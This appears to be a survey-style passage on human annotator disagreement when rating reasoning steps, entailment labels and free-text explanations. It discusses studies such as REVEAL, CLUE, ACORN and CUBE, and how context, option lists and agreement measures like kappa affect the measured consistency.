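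The instructions gave raters two standards for logical consistency. Under the instructions, a step is usually consistent if its conclusions follow from its assumptions, but consistency "can also mean" that the step doesn't contradict earlier ones. The second standard is much easier to meet, as the spider and peaches examples show. The researchers had noticed the same variation in a pilot study and clarified the guidelines, but this ambiguity remained, and it could lead people who reason in the same way to disagree.

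Research on textual entailment gives the idea of styles better support. Raters in this research label each pair of sentences "entailment", "contradiction" or, if neither applies, "neutral", which is close to judging a single logical step. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used two collections in which raters had explained their labels in their own words. One is LiveNLI, from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), and the other is from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

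A trained annotator sorted all 3,337 explanations into the eight categories of *LiTEx* (2025), an earlier scheme for classifying such explanations. Six categories cover explanations based on the text, such as "the passage doesn't mention this". The other two cover background knowledge and inferences from it. A second annotator sorted 100 explanations from each collection, and agreement between the two (kappa) was about 0.8, so the categories seem fairly reliable.

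Individual raters tended to justify their labels in different ways. Among four LiveNLI raters who judged the same 115 items, one used inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. Yet all three chose "entailment" in around 40% of their labels. They may still have disagreed about particular items, but a rater's style of justification evidently doesn't determine how strict they are.

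### Same reason, different verdict

Hong and colleagues also checked how often the reasons and the labels went together. In one text from their data, an author began with a set of hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency and what would count as evidence for or against them. Raters had to decide whether it follows that the hunches weren't realistic. Four of the eight raters chose "neutral" and the other four chose "contradiction".

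The four who chose "neutral" all gave much the same reason, that the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic. Those who chose "contradiction" had more varied reasons:

- One argued that an author who plans to write about a subject probably knows enough about it to have realistic hunches.
- Two pointed to evidence for the hunches. One of them wrote that the author gave such evidence, and the other that the author provided potential evidence.
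- One wrote only that the text didn't state that the hunches were unrealistic.

The last of these gave almost the same reason as the "neutral" group but chose a different label. Counting votes would group this rater with the three others who chose "contradiction", although their reasons have little in common. The sorting groups the raters differently. The argument about knowledgeable authors is a legitimate but generous reading. The rater who wrote that the author gave evidence seems to have slipped by misreading the text, which mentions only what would count as evidence. The last rater may have slipped too, because missing information is a reason to choose "neutral".

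In both collections, raters who gave the same type of reason tended to choose the same label, but raters who chose the same label often gave different types of reason. Hong and colleagues conclude that people differ more in their reasons than in their labels. The categories explain part of this. "The text doesn't mention this" is nearly the definition of "neutral", so two raters who both give that reason will usually agree on the label. There are also eight types of reason but only three labels, so raters have more ways to differ in their reasons.

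LiveNLI found that raters often disagree because they are answering different questions. When a sentence makes several points, one rater checks the first and another checks the second. In 16 of the 122 items, raters chose the same label but gave very different explanations. Raters who all mark a reasoning chain correct may likewise have different reasons. One may accept a step because it follows from the previous line, and another because they already knew it was true. These two raters will disagree about a step that states a familiar fact but doesn't follow from the previous line.

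### Disagreements that aren't

Sometimes raters give different answers and both are right. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) studied this by having annotators review their own disagreements. The annotators worked on offensive Reddit comments, not reasoning chains, but the task was similar in that they had to work out what a comment implied and then describe the implication through a series of questions.

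Three annotators looked again at 47 English comments, this time with each other's answers in view. They first corrected their own errors. They then sorted the remaining differences into four groups:

- *Orthogonal*: the answers differ, but both are correct.
- *Conditional*: the difference only follows from an earlier one.
- *Subjective*: the annotators read the comment differently, but accept each other's reading as valid.
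- *Disjunct*: none of the above, which usually meant that an annotator rejected someone else's reading.

One comment complained about police violence at a protest in Belgium. One annotator's answers amounted to "the police behaved badly compared to the protesters", and the others' to "the police behaved badly". The disagreement counted as orthogonal because both statements are true of the comment.

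When annotators judged whether a comment was about someone's behaviour, nature or circumstances, Fleiss' kappa for the English comments was only 0.06. All three had given the same answer for 38% of the 47 comments. This rose to 49% after they corrected their errors, and to 72% when the orthogonal cases were included. A further 15% were subjective. Kappa therefore understated a good deal of agreement, because the form treated every difference as a conflict.

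Agreement was lower for whole implications, where the annotators had to match on every question at once. They matched on 4% of comments at first, and on 43% after accounting for corrections and orthogonal cases. More than a third of the comments involved a subjective difference, and about a fifth involved one that the annotators couldn't explain away.

Schouten and colleagues chose comments on which the annotators had already agreed about the first few questions, so they left out the worst disputes. People may also be quick to call a colleague's answer reasonable. Still, REVEAL probably contains similar cases. Its raters chose one label for each step, so a rater who noticed that a step was ambiguous had to pick a meaning, and two raters who both saw the ambiguity could choose different labels.

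REVEAL probably has conditional disagreements as well. If one rater thinks a step only states a fact and another thinks it also draws an inference, only the second will judge its logic. Any difference in their later answers follows from their disagreement about the type of step.

### Noise to remove or information to keep?

Many researchers treat disagreement as noise. They assume that each step has one correct label and that disagreement means someone got it wrong, so they take a majority vote or ask another person to decide. Chu and colleagues had an adjudicator decide, which gave them the single answer per response that they needed to count failures and test automatic checkers.

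Others argue that some disagreement is information about the item. If half of all competent readers would reject a step, "readers are split" describes it more accurately than "correct" or "incorrect". A system that learns only from majority labels can't distinguish such a step from one that everybody accepts.

Whether majority voting or adjudication is better depends on why raters disagree. Majority voting works very well against slips. If each of five raters independently slips on 10% of steps, the majority will be wrong on fewer than 1%. Voting works badly when raters have different thresholds for how large a gap in reasoning they accept. If 40% of suitable raters would reject a step because its gap is too big, a random panel of five will reject it about 32% of the time, so the "correct" label depends on who is on the panel. An adjudicator would only add one more person's threshold, unless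 they had a rule for how large a gap to accept.

The opposite mistake is to treat slips as points of view. The rater who misread the text about hunches made an error that a system shouldn't learn. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate errors from real variation with a second round of judging. Four raters first labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave four judgments on each of 1,933 explanations. Under this approach, a label counts as real variation if somebody chose it for a valid reason, and as an error otherwise.

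In REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues published all five verdicts on every step, but tested automatic checkers only on chains where raters weren't badly split on any step. This makes the test fairer, because a checker's answer can't be marked right or wrong if the step has no settled label. However, the scores don't show how checkers handle the chains that people find hardest.

Collecting many opinions is expensive, so researchers have also tried to estimate how human opinions vary from a model's own reasoning. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that a model often considers every option before choosing one. In one example, the question is how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. DeepSeek-R1's chain gives reasons for "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud", describes the first two as both possible, and ends with the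 answer "accomplished". The answer alone doesn't show this uncertainty, which human raters might share.

Chen and colleagues extracted the statements for and against each option and matched them to the chain's wording. They gave these statements to a smaller language model, which ranked the options, and compared its ranking with one based on human ratings. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings when the smaller model was given only the statements in favour of each option, the setup that worked best. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings had the same order every time.

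| What the smaller model saw | VariErr | Social IQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and options only | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Explanations by people | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Statements from DeepSeek-R1's chains | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Statements from QwQ's chains | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The statements helped on all three collections. Human explanations helped much more on VariErr, where raters had written clear reasons for particular labels. On the other two, the only human explanations were a few vague comments, which made the rankings worse.

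The method predicts the order of people's preferences among the labels better than the share of people who choose each one. On VariErr, the smaller model's predicted shares for the three labels differed from the real ones by about 28 percentage points without the statements and about 26 with them. Chen and colleagues argue that order matters more, because exact shares change from one group of raters to the next. But order also changes between groups. When they compared the labels that different groups had given to the same 15 items, the order matched in only 43% of comparisons.

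*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became worse at predicting disagreement when people disagreed a lot. Step-by-step reasoning did help models trained on human feedback. These findings may still be compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who used what a model wrote about every option and largely ignored which one it chose. Training that rewards a single right answer could leave the alternatives in the chain but make the model too confident in its final answer.

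Neither method would replace a second round of judging for reasoning chains, because the people in these studies rated answers and sentences, not chains. REVEAL already contains most of the material for such a round. Researchers could show new raters the five written reasons for each disputed verdict, without the names or the vote count, and ask which reasons are sound.

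## Do a shared context and a list of options make people agree?

Two raters who reason equally well can still disagree about a chain if they imagine different situations or understand the task differently. Researchers might prevent this by giving both raters the same background or a short list of answers to choose from. Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues (2021) did both in *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules*. They noticed no inconsistent responses, which they attributed to the shared context.

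### The CLUE study

CLUE is a program that handles commands to a digital assistant containing a condition, an action and a goal. In one example, a user asks for a reminder to bring an umbrella if the weather is bad tomorrow, because they want to stay warm. The user doesn't explain how an umbrella would keep them warm. CLUE looks for a chain of reasoning that connects the action to the goal, using COMET, a language model trained to write everyday causes and effects.

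CLUE then prompts the user to explain why bringing an umbrella helps them stay warm, and lists the reasons from its five highest-scoring chains: the user needs an umbrella, the user stays dry, it rains, the umbrella gets wet, and rain gets on the user. A sixth option is "None of the above". The user picks one option and explains it in if-then statements. Here the user picked staying dry, and explained that using the umbrella would keep them dry and that being dry would keep them warm. A user who rejects all five reasons gives their own explanation, which CLUE adds to its knowledge.

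The study had 29 participants, all students or recent graduates with a background in computer science or engineering. Each worked on nine or ten commands, for a total of 288 trials on 129 different commands. At least two people worked on each command, 2.2 on average. The commands came from an existing dataset, so participants were reasoning about goals the researchers had given them rather than their own.

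Users validated 64.86% of the chains that CLUE extracted. This probably means that they chose one of the five reasons they saw, and not "None of the above", about 65% of the time. It probably doesn't mean that they accepted 65% of the reasons, because they could choose only one from each list. Finding one acceptable reason among five is a fairly easy standard to meet. If each reason independently had a 19% chance of being acceptable, a list of five would contain at least one acceptable reason about 65% of the time.

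An accepted chain was also rarely enough to complete the task, because CLUE had to explain both how the action served the goal and how the condition affected it. An older program, CORGI, tried each command first and succeeded in 65 of the 288 trials. CLUE succeeded in 23 of the remaining 223.

In a separate test without ordinary users, expert evaluators looked for chains that connected the action to the goal. With the best search method, they accepted a chain for 67 of 132 commands. Some of these chains were quite loose. In one command, the user asked for a less congested route because they wanted to spend less time driving, and the chain connected this request to that goal through the idea "I drive fast".

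### What counts as inconsistent?

Arabshahi and colleagues write that they "did not experience any inconsistencies" between users' responses, because everyone who worked on a command received the same goal. They add that contradictory chains are difficult to produce in the same context. They also say that the options improved users' responses by showing them what kind of knowledge CLUE needed.

Arabshahi and colleagues seem to use "inconsistent" to mean "contradictory", and people can disagree about the best reason without contradicting each other. One user might say that an umbrella keeps them warm by keeping them dry, and another that it blocks the wind. The researchers think two different chains can both be correct, because people have different habits, preferences and ways of speaking. That seems right, since an umbrella can do both things. But it also means that users could have chosen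 different options for every command without being inconsistent in this sense.

The paper doesn't report how often two users chose the same option. It also has no condition in which users saw a command without its goal, or a question without the list of options, so it doesn't test whether the goal or the list makes people agree.

Even if the missing percentage were available, it would need a correction for chance. Suppose each user independently had a 35% chance of choosing "None of the above". If the five reasons were equally popular, two users would choose the same option 21% of the time. If everyone who chose a reason picked the same one, two users would match 54% of the time. A researcher would also have to compare the written explanations, because people can choose the same answer for different reasons, as Hong and colleagues found with labels for pairs of sentences.

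### The same goal without a list

*Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning* (2020), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, offers a rough comparison. In its user study, 28 people worked on ten commands with CORGI. They saw the whole command, including the goal, but answered open questions.

In one command, the user asked for a reminder to close the windows if the forecast mentioned thunderstorms, because they wanted to keep their home dry. CORGI asked, "How do I know if 'I keep my home dry'?" About 40% of the novice users gave useful answers, such as saying they would close the windows. One user answered "if the floor is not wet", and another "if the temperature is above 80".

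All of these users saw the same goal and their answers still diverged, so a shared goal isn't enough by itself. But CORGI's question was also poorly worded. "How do I know" invites people to name a sign that their home is dry, so a dry floor is a reasonable answer. CLUE asks why the action helps, which makes it clearer that the answer should be a cause. Users may have given CLUE better answers because of this wording rather than the list.

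The CORGI study supports the idea that people do better when they know what kind of answer the system needs. The four participants who already knew CORGI well completed 35% of their tasks, compared with about 16% for the novices. The experienced participants did this without a list of options, so a list is only one way to tell people what kind of answer to give.

### More context, more disagreement

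Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether context reduces disagreement. They first asked about 50 people to judge each of some 500 pairs of sentences, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. For a fifth of the pairs, the raters split between different answers, with more than 20% of them in a second group. This may be because the sentences had no context, so people filled in the missing details differently.

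To test the effect of context, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word, such as "boating" with "picnicking", using 300 word pairs. Raters judged each substitution at three levels of context: the two words alone, the two sentences, and the new sentence with the whole original paragraph.

| What raters saw | Variance of the ratings | Evidence of separate groups |
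|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The last column shows how much better a statistical model predicts new ratings if it can sort raters into several groups. Both measures rose with more context, the opposite of what Pavlick and Kwiatkowski expected.

When raters saw only the words, they generally agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When they saw the full paragraph, which was about a canal and what people use its water for, many thought the sentence about picnicking was false, while a smaller group still thought it could be true or false.

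Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default interpretations of isolated words. A paragraph gives them more to reason about, such as what the writer is trying to say, and they don't all reason the same way. But the researchers call the study exploratory, partly because a paragraph takes more effort to read. Tired raters would give more scattered answers, which would increase the variance, but they would be less likely to form distinct groups, so the last column is better evidence of real disagreement. The values in that column rise from words to sentences, but the difference between sentences and paragraphs is not significant.

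The variance may also have risen because of how Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rescaled the answers. They adjusted each rater's answers so that every batch had the same overall spread. If the paragraphs made the substitutions more alike, for example by making nearly all of them doubtful, the typical answers would move closer together on the slider. Rescaling would then make disagreements of the same size look larger.

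The experiment still shows that extra context doesn't reliably make people agree. It is weaker evidence about CLUE, because the goal in a command, unlike a Wikipedia paragraph, tells a rater what the question is for.

### When context helps

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about what a sentence means. Context can remove uncertainty about meaning if it shows which meaning the writer intended. The paper leaves open whether such context would improve agreement.

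*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) provides some evidence that a shared context and a list of options would help people agree. Annotators judged inferences from sentences chosen for their ambiguity, and they agreed very little (Fleiss' kappa of 0.12). When the researchers rewrote the sentences so that each had one meaning, kappa rose to 0.67. When asked about each meaning separately, 93.7% of annotators on average accepted all the real ones, which suggests that they hadn't simply missed the other meanings. But they also accepted false meanings 46.7% of the time, so some of them were probably just being generous.

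The goal in the umbrella command may work like one of these rewritten sentences. Without the goal, one user might think of protecting a laptop and another of staying out of the sun. Once the command includes the goal of staying warm, both can rule out those reasons.

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) comes closest to testing this. The study used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowd workers judged whether one of the recommender's replies was relevant to the request and how useful it was. Different groups of workers saw different background information. When judging usefulness, they also saw what the person looking for a film said next. The table shows how well the workers agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa.

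| Background that raters saw | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None of the earlier conversation | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The person's original request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the person wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Raters agreed more about relevance as they saw more of the conversation. They agreed least about usefulness when they saw the whole conversation, the largest of the three amounts tested. Siro and colleagues explain this with cases where the history and the next message support different ratings. For example, the recommender might suggest a film that had already come up, and the other person might then say they would watch it. A rater who knows only about the next message will probably call the suggestion useful,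 but one who also knows the history has to decide which matters more.

Raters agreed most when they saw only the original request, which fits the idea that a shared goal helps. But showing them GPT-4's statement of the goal didn't increase agreement. GPT-4 may have described some goals badly, or the differences may be partly chance, since with only 40 conversations a kappa could be off by 0.1 or more.

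Siro and colleagues also warn that raters who saw the original request often agreed on a label that may not have been the most accurate. Seeing the earlier conversation also changed the labels. Raters who saw none of it and raters who saw all of it gave the same usefulness label in only 15% of cases. Random choice among the three labels would have produced a match in a third of cases.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller effect with questions to chatbots. Many of these questions leave out important details. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. The researchers had language models write such details as follow-up questions and answers. Three people then compared two chatbots' responses and chose the better one or a tie. The researchers tested three pairs of chatbots, with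 100 questions per pair.

Agreement here means the share of votes that matched the most common vote. When both the chatbots and the raters had the extra details, this share rose from 66% to 75% for one pair of chatbots. It rose by 3 and 5 points for the other two pairs, but those increases could be chance. None of these figures is very high, given that choosing at random among the three verdicts would produce about 63% agreement.

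Raters who saw the details also had to check each response against each one before choosing. This checklist may have helped as much as the details did, because raters could use it to see which features of a response to compare. CLUE's list could similarly help its users see what kind of answer to look for.

### Rating one answer and choosing the best

Most of the evidence on options comes from studies of answers, not reasoning chains. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the same answers to 250 questions in two ways. Some people rated a single answer on the five-point plausibility scale without seeing the alternatives. Others saw the full list and chose the best answer. Half the questions came from Social IQA, which offers three answers per question, and half from CommonsenseQA,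 which offers five.

| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Rating one answer alone | Choosing the best from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.64 | 0.71 |

People agreed more when they chose from a list, but the list may not have changed anyone's opinion. Suppose a strict rater gives "relieved" a 3 and "proud" a 4, while a generous rater gives them a 4 and a 5. Their scores differ for both answers, but both raters would choose "proud" as the best. Choosing between answers removes the effect of differences in strictness, which are a common cause of disagreement about reasoning chains.

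The comparison also changes two things at once, because the people who saw the list chose from it instead of rating each answer. To isolate the list's effect, researchers could ask a third group to rate every answer with the alternatives in view. If their ratings agreed no better than ratings of single answers, the higher alpha would come from choosing rather than from seeing the list.

People sometimes choose a different answer from a list than the one they rate highest when they see each answer alone. In 22.4% of the questions from each collection, the answer with the highest average rating was not the official one. When people saw the full list for these questions, they chose the official answer about 70% of the time. Seeing the alternatives may have helped them understand the question. Some of the difference is probably also noise, because each average came from only five ratings.

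Palta and colleagues also found that many of these questions were ambiguous. One was the earlier question about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test. "Proud" had an average rating of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6. All three are above 3, the score for "plausible", so a rater who has to choose one must reject two reasonable answers. This isn't unusual, since the second-best answer averaged about 3 in both collections. When the two best answers had similar ratings, people were more likely to disagree about which one to choose.

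The main problem with choosing a reasoning chain from a list is that the best option can still be bad. In the umbrella example, "because I stay dry" is a good reason, but it is also listed against a weak one, "because the umbrella gets wet". If CLUE had found only weak reasons, some users might have chosen the least bad one instead of "None of the above". The study would then have counted that chain as valid, even though the same users would have rejected it if they had seen it alone.

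### How a short list can create agreement

A list can also produce agreement by leaving out the answers that people would otherwise give. Suppose that many people answer the umbrella question in their own words:

- 40% say that an umbrella keeps them dry.
- 25% say that it blocks the wind.
- 20% say that they won't have to stand in the cold until the rain stops.
- 15% each give a reason that nobody else gives.

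Two people picked at random would give the same reason about 26% of the time. Showing the same people a list in which staying dry is the only sensible reason would raise agreement without changing anyone's mind about umbrellas. If everyone accepts staying dry as close enough, agreement rises to 100%. If the 60% who had other reasons choose "None of the above", agreement rises to 52%, because the form counts all their reasons as the same answer.

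A list can improve people's answers too. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a language task in which workers disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a situation other than their own. It suggests that workers could reach a consensus by telling each other what they had imagined. A list of reasons might have the same effect without a discussion. Someone who had thought only of the wind might read "because I stay dry" and decide it is a better reason.

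Agreement depends on which options are listed as well as how many. CLUE's list includes both "because it rains" and "because rain gets on me". Two users with the same idea could choose different ones and appear to disagree.

### Candidate answers and response categories

CLUE's five reasons are candidate answers that a person chooses between, whereas the response categories on a rating form, such as "valid" and "a fact is missing", are for recording a verdict. Adding response categories can lower raw agreement even if people's opinions stay the same. In Jhamtani and Clark's data, for example, workers agreed on 74% of chains when the researchers counted two categories, but on 45% when they counted all six.

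Two workers who reject a chain agree if the only way to reject it is "invalid", but disagree if the form lists reasons and one ticks "a fact is missing" while the other ticks "the facts don't combine". The agreement expected by chance also falls, from 50% with two equally common categories to 17% with six. A lower percentage therefore doesn't show that a longer form makes raters worse, and CLUE doesn't show that any list of boxes makes them agree. "None of the above" belongs to both groups, because it is listed as a candidate answer but judges all the candidates.

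*Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used an arrangement similar to CLUE's and did report agreement. Its questions were about how everyday events are related, such as what could be both an effect of one event and a reason for another. Three crowd workers saw the same short story, question and candidate answers. They could also say that none of the answers was correct or that the story made no sense.

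Two workers gave the same verdict on an option 78% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.445. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 60% and that workers accepted about 27% of the options. When one worker accepted an option, another accepted it only about 60% of the time. Much of the 78% therefore comes from options both workers rejected.

Two workers would agree on a whole question less often than on a single option, just as people agree less often on whole chains than on single steps. If two workers agree on each of five options 78% of the time, and the options are independent, they would agree on all five 29% of the time.

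Fang and colleagues chose their workers by giving 120 people a qualifying test and keeping the 53 who did best, all of whom matched the researchers' own answers at least 85% of the time. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that fitted one event in the story but not the others. The workers all had the same context, but evidently some didn't use all of it. The researchers later settled the most disputed answers themselves, so the finished dataset has a single correct answer even where the workers disagreed.

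### Two options and an even split

People can disagree about a shared story even when they have only two answers to choose from. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 judgments on each of 1,532 short stories for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* People read the beginning and ending of a story and chose which of two events was more likely to have led from one to the other. For most stories, they either nearly all agreed or split almost evenly.

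In one story, Sadie is on a huge hike and pushes herself to reach the peak. Of the 100 people, 58 thought it more likely that she had almost given up halfway, and 42 that she had wanted to get to the top. In another, Uncle Jock becomes rich and is poor again a year later. Extravagant spending got 48 votes as the explanation, and poor management of his money got 52.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain these splits. Workers had to pass a test and a training phase, and the researchers blocked those who did badly on easy questions hidden among the real ones. When 100 new people judged a sample of 200 stories, their votes split in nearly the same proportions as before.

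The better explanation is that both answers are often good. Sadie could have wanted to reach the top and almost given up on the way, and extravagant spending is one way to manage money poorly. This supports Arabshahi and colleagues' view that two different chains can both be correct. A shared context and a short list remove some of the ways people can differ, but they can't guarantee agreement because they don't help anyone choose between two good reasons.

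Researchers could test both of CLUE's explanations by dividing users into four groups. Two groups would see the goal in each command and two would not. Within each pair, one group would get a list of options and the other an open question. All users would explain their answers, and new raters who didn't know the users' groups would then judge whether two users had given the same reason.

If the goal matters, explanations should match more often among users who saw it, with or without a list. If the list mainly excludes other answers, users would choose the same options, but their explanations would be no more alike than answers to the open question. If the list helps users think of better reasons, their explanations should become more alike too.

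## How consistent are judgements of open-ended justifications?

Most machine-written justifications are free text, and people usually judge them one at a time, without a list of alternatives. Even when researchers divide quality into separate aspects, people agree much more on some than on others.

### Eight questions about one explanation

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 3,500 free-text explanations for answers to two commonsense tests, CommonsenseQA and BCOPA. Each BCOPA question describes an event and asks which of two options is its cause or result. People wrote 2,000 of the explanations, GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000, and the remaining 500 were human explanations that GPT-3.5 had edited for fluency.

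Five people from a pool of 28 rated each explanation on eight aspects. The researchers picked the pool by hand after a qualifying test with 700 participants and some trial rounds.

One BCOPA question asks why a woman awakened, and the options are that she took sleeping pills or that her husband was snoring. GPT-3.5 generated the explanation that taking sleeping pills directly causes awakening, whereas a snoring husband causes it indirectly. Most raters found this well written, free of unnecessary information and clear about the difference between the options, but they also found it false and gave it one star out of five.

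The table shows how well the raters agreed (Krippendorff's alpha), and what happened to alpha when the researchers replaced a random rater with GPT-4o.

| Aspect | What raters decided | Five people | Four people and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Which answer does it justify, if any? | 0.866 | 0.859 |
| Contrastive | Does it clearly show the difference between the answers? | 0.784 | 0.794 |
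| Related | Is it relevant to the question and answers? | 0.655 | 0.666 |
| Overall | How good is it, from one to five stars? | 0.613 | 0.624 |
| New information | How much does it add: none, some, sufficient or ample? | 0.442 | 0.485 |
| Unnecessary information | Does it contain any? | 0.433 | 0.416 |
| Factual | Are its facts generally true, if it states any? | 0.399 | 0.441 |
| Well-written | Is it coherent, grammatical and fluent? | 0.365 | 0.409 |
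| Average | | 0.570 | 0.587 |

Raters agreed most about which answer an explanation supports. They could identify this without deciding whether the support was good. They agreed least about whether the explanation was well written. That question combines grammar, fluency and coherence, and each rater has to decide how many mistakes are too many.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to explain how neural networks work internally, found a similar gap in agreement. Kappa was 0.96 for a yes-or-no question about the agents' final output, but 0.46 for whether a proposed experiment fully tested a hypothesis.

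Lopsided labels don't explain the low agreement on "well-written" in ACORN, because the labels for "related" were more lopsided. By majority vote, 93% of explanations were related and 72% were well written. Based on those shares, two raters probably agreed about 95% of the time on relevance but only about 75% of the time on writing.

The choice of explanations probably raised some of the higher agreement scores. In five of ACORN's eight groups of explanations, at most 2% were contrastive, and in the other three about 95% were. Raters could therefore agree on this criterion just by noticing whether an explanation discussed the other answer. Average star ratings also ranged from 1.9 for CoS-E to 4.3 for a new set of carefully written BCOPA explanations. Agreeing that the BCOPA explanations are better is easier than agreeing on how two explanations from the same group compare. Within ECQA, for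 instance, Wiegreffe and colleagues' workers barely agreed on which explanations were acceptable.

Raters agreed more on the stars than on the aspects that seem to determine them. When Brassard and colleagues trained a model to predict the star rating from the other aspects, new information was the most important and factuality came second, but alpha was below 0.45 for both. This may be because alpha can treat four stars versus five as a small disagreement, while any disagreement on a yes-or-no question is complete. Opposite disagreements may also cancel out, for example when one rater is harsher about facts and another about style. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports this pattern for students' answers to online reasoning tasks, where raters often disagreed on single criteria but their total scores were more consistent. Two people can therefore give the same total for different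 reasons, as they can with a simple verdict.

### What the model's agreement shows

Replacing one of the five human raters with GPT-4o raised agreement on six of the eight aspects, though mostly by very little. The changes look small partly because the replacement affects only four of the ten pairs of raters. If the other six pairs agreed as well as before, GPT-4o's agreement with individual people about writing was about 0.48, compared with 0.37 between people. By the same calculation, a smaller model, Gemma-2 27B, had an agreement with people of only about 0.19 on unnecessary information, compared with 0.43 between people.

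A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it usually gives the most common answer, because each person also has habits that others don't share. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the model is a better judge.

Brassard and colleagues also compared the models with the majority verdict of the five people. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with that verdict, but the correlation was only 0.46 for ratings of unnecessary information. The researchers advise against replacing human raters completely.

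The researchers also tested whether a model could replace the third person on a panel of three. The majority verdict of three people correlated at 0.89 with the verdict of all five, while that of two people and a model reached 0.83 at best. This comparison favours the third person, whose vote was already part of the five-person verdict. A fairer test would compare both panels with the verdict of five new people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

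### A rubric with levels

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) used a rubric based on those that teachers use to mark essays. Their dataset, CUBE, has 26,000 explanations written by people and six language models for tasks such as reading comprehension and spotting fallacies. The rubric sorts explanations into three types, each adding to the requirements of the one before.

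| Type | What it must contain | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | A choice of answer and a reason | Correct grammar, suitable words, clear links between sentences, no excess, appropriate content, overall coherence |
| Justification | Also evidence | The evidence is plausible |
| Argument | Also emotive language, or qualifiers such as hedges | The writer's stance is clear |

Raters start with the first row and stop at the first failure. "The right answer is C, because it is the final part of the sequence" contains a choice and a reason, but no evidence, so it is a commentary at most. An explanation with excellent evidence but a redundant sentence counts as a bad commentary, though another rater who doesn't mind that sentence can continue and call it a good argument.

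Ordinary kappa would count those two labels as a complete disagreement, even though the raters differ mainly about one sentence. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues therefore designed a measure that gives partial credit. "Commentary" against "justification" gets 67% because a commentary has two of the three parts that a justification needs. "Commentary" against "argument" gets 50%. On this measure, agreement between two expert raters on the type of explanation was 0.86 across 920 explanations. A version that also counts the individual yes-or-no judgments gave 0.878.

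These figures look much better than ACORN's, but the measure doesn't correct for chance. One expert labelled 221 explanations as arguments and the other labelled 422. If both had assigned labels at random, at the rates they actually used, they would have scored about 0.75 for type. Correcting for this as kappa does reduces 0.86 to about 0.43. Given their totals, the experts can have agreed on the type of at most 78% of the explanations.

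The measure also overstated the models' agreement with the human experts. Command R+, one of the six models, labelled 894 of the 920 explanations "justification" and still scored 0.831. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues noticed this and designed a second measure that penalizes overuse of a single label, on which Command R+ came last. They used the second measure to choose a model as a third rater, but the 0.86 figure for people comes from the first.

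Partial credit can have the same effect on an ordinary rating scale. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two legal annotators scored a model's descriptions of the issues in court judgments from 1 to 5. They gave the same score for how general a description was only 64% of the time, but Gwet's AC2 was 0.93. Most of their scores were at the top of the scale, and AC2 treats the difference between a 4 and a 5 as a very small disagreement.

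Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric doesn't directly assess the quality of the reasoning. Two raters can agree that a text is a good justification, with a choice, a reason and plausible evidence, even if the answer it supports is wrong.

### How low agreement can fall

Agreement can be much lower than in ACORN when raters score usefulness or soundness directly. In *SALKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied programs that use a knowledge graph, a database of linked concepts, to answer commonsense questions. Ten people scored how useful certain paths through the graph were as support for the program's answer, from 0 ("definitely not useful") to 2 ("definitely useful"). Fleiss' kappa was 0.21 in one study and 0.13 in another.

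The paths were not free text, and some would be hard for anyone to judge. In one example from the paper, a teakettle is a kind of *x* and water is located at *x*, but the path doesn't specify *x*. Chan and colleagues conclude that human judgment may not be the best measure of an explanation's quality. That seems reasonable for these paths, though presenting them more clearly might have raised agreement.

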